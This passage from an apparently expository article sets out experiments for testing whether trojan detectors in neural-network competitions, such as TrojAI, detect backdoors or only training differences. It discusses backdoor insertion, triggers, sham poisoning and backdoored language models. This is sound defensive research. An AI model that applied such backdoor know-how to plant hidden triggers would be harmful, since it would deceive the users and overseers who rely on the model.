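The next step is to compare networks with the same settings. In the invented competition, the detector that used only the number of epochs had an AUC of 0.80 overall, but its AUC would be 0.50 both among the networks trained for 20 epochs and among those trained for 10. A detector that also picked up a trace of the trojan would score above 0.50 within each group.

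This test works best in large rounds. With 144 clean and 144 trojaned networks, the AUC of a useless classifier typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03, so a moderate leak would be visible. With 24 of each, the typical difference is 0.08. The researchers would also have to test the classifier on networks not used to fit it, because a flexible classifier can memorise dozens of settings.

No one seems to have published this test for a TrojAI round, though the materials are public. NIST has released the code for its sensitivity study, and researchers could train its decision trees to predict the clean or trojaned label instead of a detector's mistakes. The test would still miss anything the organisers did not record, such as a difference in the number of training steps that the number of epochs does not show.

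### Pairs that differ only in the trojan

Researchers can deal with unrecorded differences by training networks in pairs. Both networks in a pair start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order, with the same settings, except that some of the trojaned network's examples contain a trigger and a wrong label. If a detector's AUC fell from 0.95 in the competition to 0.50 on these pairs, the detector must have relied on something the pairing removed. If the AUC stayed at 0.95, differences in the ordinary training settings could not explain the detector's performance.

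Fields and colleagues ran a small version of this test for the final-layer signature, the unusually high average weight in the target class's row. They trained two trojaned and two clean networks on unbalanced traffic-sign data, under identical conditions apart from the choice of target class, and only the trojaned ones had the outlier. With 43 classes, the highest row would match the target in both trojaned networks by chance about once in 1,850 times. The outlier also moved when the target changed, which a general effect of longer training would not explain.

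Lelle and Bulut also matched clean and backdoored language models closely in their 2026 studies, but they tested their own detection methods, not the detectors that won competitions.

Pairs have to be compared with the variation that occurs without a trojan. NIST researchers measured both in very small networks that classified points on a plane as blue or orange. The trojan was a patch of orange-labelled points inside the blue region. Each network had six hidden layers of eight units, and the researchers recorded which units in each layer had positive outputs for each point. Eight units can form 256 patterns of positive and non-positive outputs, so two classes that shared the patterns equally would have 128 (2⁷) each. The researchers then scored how far each class fell short of using its share:

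inefficiency = 7 + Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ,

where *q*ᵢ is the share of the class's points that produce pattern *i*. A class whose points are spread evenly over all 128 patterns scores 0, and one whose points are spread evenly over 16 patterns scores 3. The researchers expected the score to fall for the class that contained the trojan, because the network would need more patterns to represent the exception.

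For two sizes of patch, the blue class's score was lower in the trojaned network by at least 0.45 in every layer, while the orange class's score was higher by at least 0.70. Making the patch 2.25 times larger made the differences about 2.2 to 2.4 times larger. Because the differences grew almost in proportion to the patch, this suggests that the trojan caused them.

But retraining the same clean network from new random weights also changed the scores, with a standard deviation of up to about 0.46. The difference between two such networks would then have a standard deviation of up to 0.65, so two clean networks could easily differ by as much as the trojaned and clean ones did (0.45 and 0.70). In a harder task with a spiral pattern, the trojan changed the scores by only about 0.03.

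### Training on triggers with correct labels

Even in a perfectly matched pair, the trojaned network's training differs from the clean network's in two ways, because it includes both pictures with triggers and wrong labels. Sham poisoning separates the effects of the two. The organisers add the same triggers to the same pictures but keep the correct labels, so nothing in the training teaches the network a trojan.

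A full experiment would have five groups.

| Group | Extra training | Triggers in the pictures | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean | No | No | No |
| Clean with extra training | Yes | No | No |
| Sham-poisoned | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mislabelled | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trojaned | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers would run an existing detector on all five groups without retraining it. If its scores jumped between the first two groups, it would be responding to the amount of training. If it flagged the sham-poisoned networks, it would be responding to exposure to triggers, for example by testing whether a network had been trained on coloured polygons. If it flagged the mislabelled networks, which had to memorise wrong answers that no trigger predicted, it would be responding to memorisation or poor training. If it flagged only the last group, it would be responding to the link between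 the trigger and the wrong answer, or to a mark left only by learning that link.

Sham poisoning trains a network to ignore the trigger, which could make the network look cleaner than an ordinary clean one. A detector would then separate sham-poisoned from trojaned networks too easily, so the experiment also needs the ordinary clean group.

An attack called WaNet uses a slight warping of the picture as its trigger. Also training the network on differently warped pictures with correct labels made it learn the intended warping rather than stray marks in the pixels. Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers, then found larger patterns that were harder to recognise as suspicious. The extra training had removed a by-product that made the trojan easier to find. However, those networks were all trojaned, so the result does not show how a detector would treat a sham-poisoned clean network.

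Bulut's control models learned to use the suspicious web address only when a task called for it. This training was close to sham poisoning, and the detection method rarely flagged the models. No one seems to have published a similar test of the leading detectors from TrojAI or the 2022 challenge.

### Two groups of clean networks

Another experiment uses only clean networks. The researchers make two groups with different programs or settings, label one group "trojaned", and train a detector to tell them apart. For the 2022 challenge, one group could be ordinary clean networks and the other clean networks with an extra stage of training.

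If a weight classifier separated these groups with an AUC of 0.99, that would show the method can reach a competition-winning score without any trojans. It would not prove that the method did so in the competition, where a trace of the trojan was also available. An AUC near 0.50 would favor the method, because it would mean this particular difference in training was too faint for the classifier to use.

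The researchers should also randomly assign two labels to networks from a single group and train the detector to predict them. Its AUC on new networks should be close to 0.50. A clearly higher score would mean an error in the experiment, such as copies of one network in both the training and test sets.

In Eilertsen and colleagues' study of ordinary networks, classifiers could identify a network's training dataset and optimiser from its weights. Those networks varied far more than the ones in a typical competition round, so the study does not show how well a detector could pick up the small differences between the clean and trojaned halves of a round.

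In a related test, which needs no retraining, researchers would run a detector from a real competition on clean networks from several outside sources and count the false alarms. If it flagged 5% of the competition's clean networks but 60% of the outside ones, it would have learned features of the organisers' clean networks that clean networks in general don't share.

### Removing the trojan

The last experiment starts with networks a detector has correctly flagged. The researchers remove the trojan, check that the trigger no longer works, and run the detector again. If the score falls to the level of the clean networks' scores, the detector was responding to the trojan or to something the repair removed with it. If the score stays high, the detector was responding to something else.

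The repair also changes the network, so the clean networks need the same treatment. Suppose a detector's average score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 for the trojaned networks and stays at 0.2 for the clean ones. Removing the trojan probably caused the fall. If the clean networks' average also rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the repair would have made all the networks look alike to the detector, and the result would provide little evidence about the trojan.

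TrojAI had much of what this experiment requires, because some of its later rounds asked teams to repair networks instead of detecting trojans. For classifiers, the programme scored a repair of a trojaned network by its fidelity:

fidelity = (*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*S*₀ × *A*₁/*A*₀.

*S*₀ and *A*₀ are the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary inputs before the repair, and *S*₁ and *A*₁ are the same measures after it. If a repair cut the attack success rate from 98% to 4.9% and the accuracy from 99% to 97%, its fidelity would be 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.93. The repaired networks with the highest fidelity would be the best candidates for a second run of the detectors. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

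A score that stays high after a repair would be hard to interpret, because a by-product of inserting the trojan can remain after the trojan stops working. A language model might stop responding to the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" but still complete it from memory. A detector that looks for memorised phrases would keep flagging the model, correctly, since somebody had tampered with it. The experiment separates the working trojan from everything else, but only the other controls can show whether what remains is a by-product of inserting the trojan or an artifact of making the set.

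Some attacks insert a trojan by changing a trained network's weights directly, and researchers could use them to test whether a detector relies on by-products of training. They could apply such an attack to half of a group of clean networks and make random changes of the same size to the other half, so that both halves had the same training history. If a detector trained on ordinary competition networks still picked out the trojaned half, it could not be relying on the length of training, the order of the data or the starting weights. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a trojan inserted by editing weights may leave a different mark from one inserted by training.
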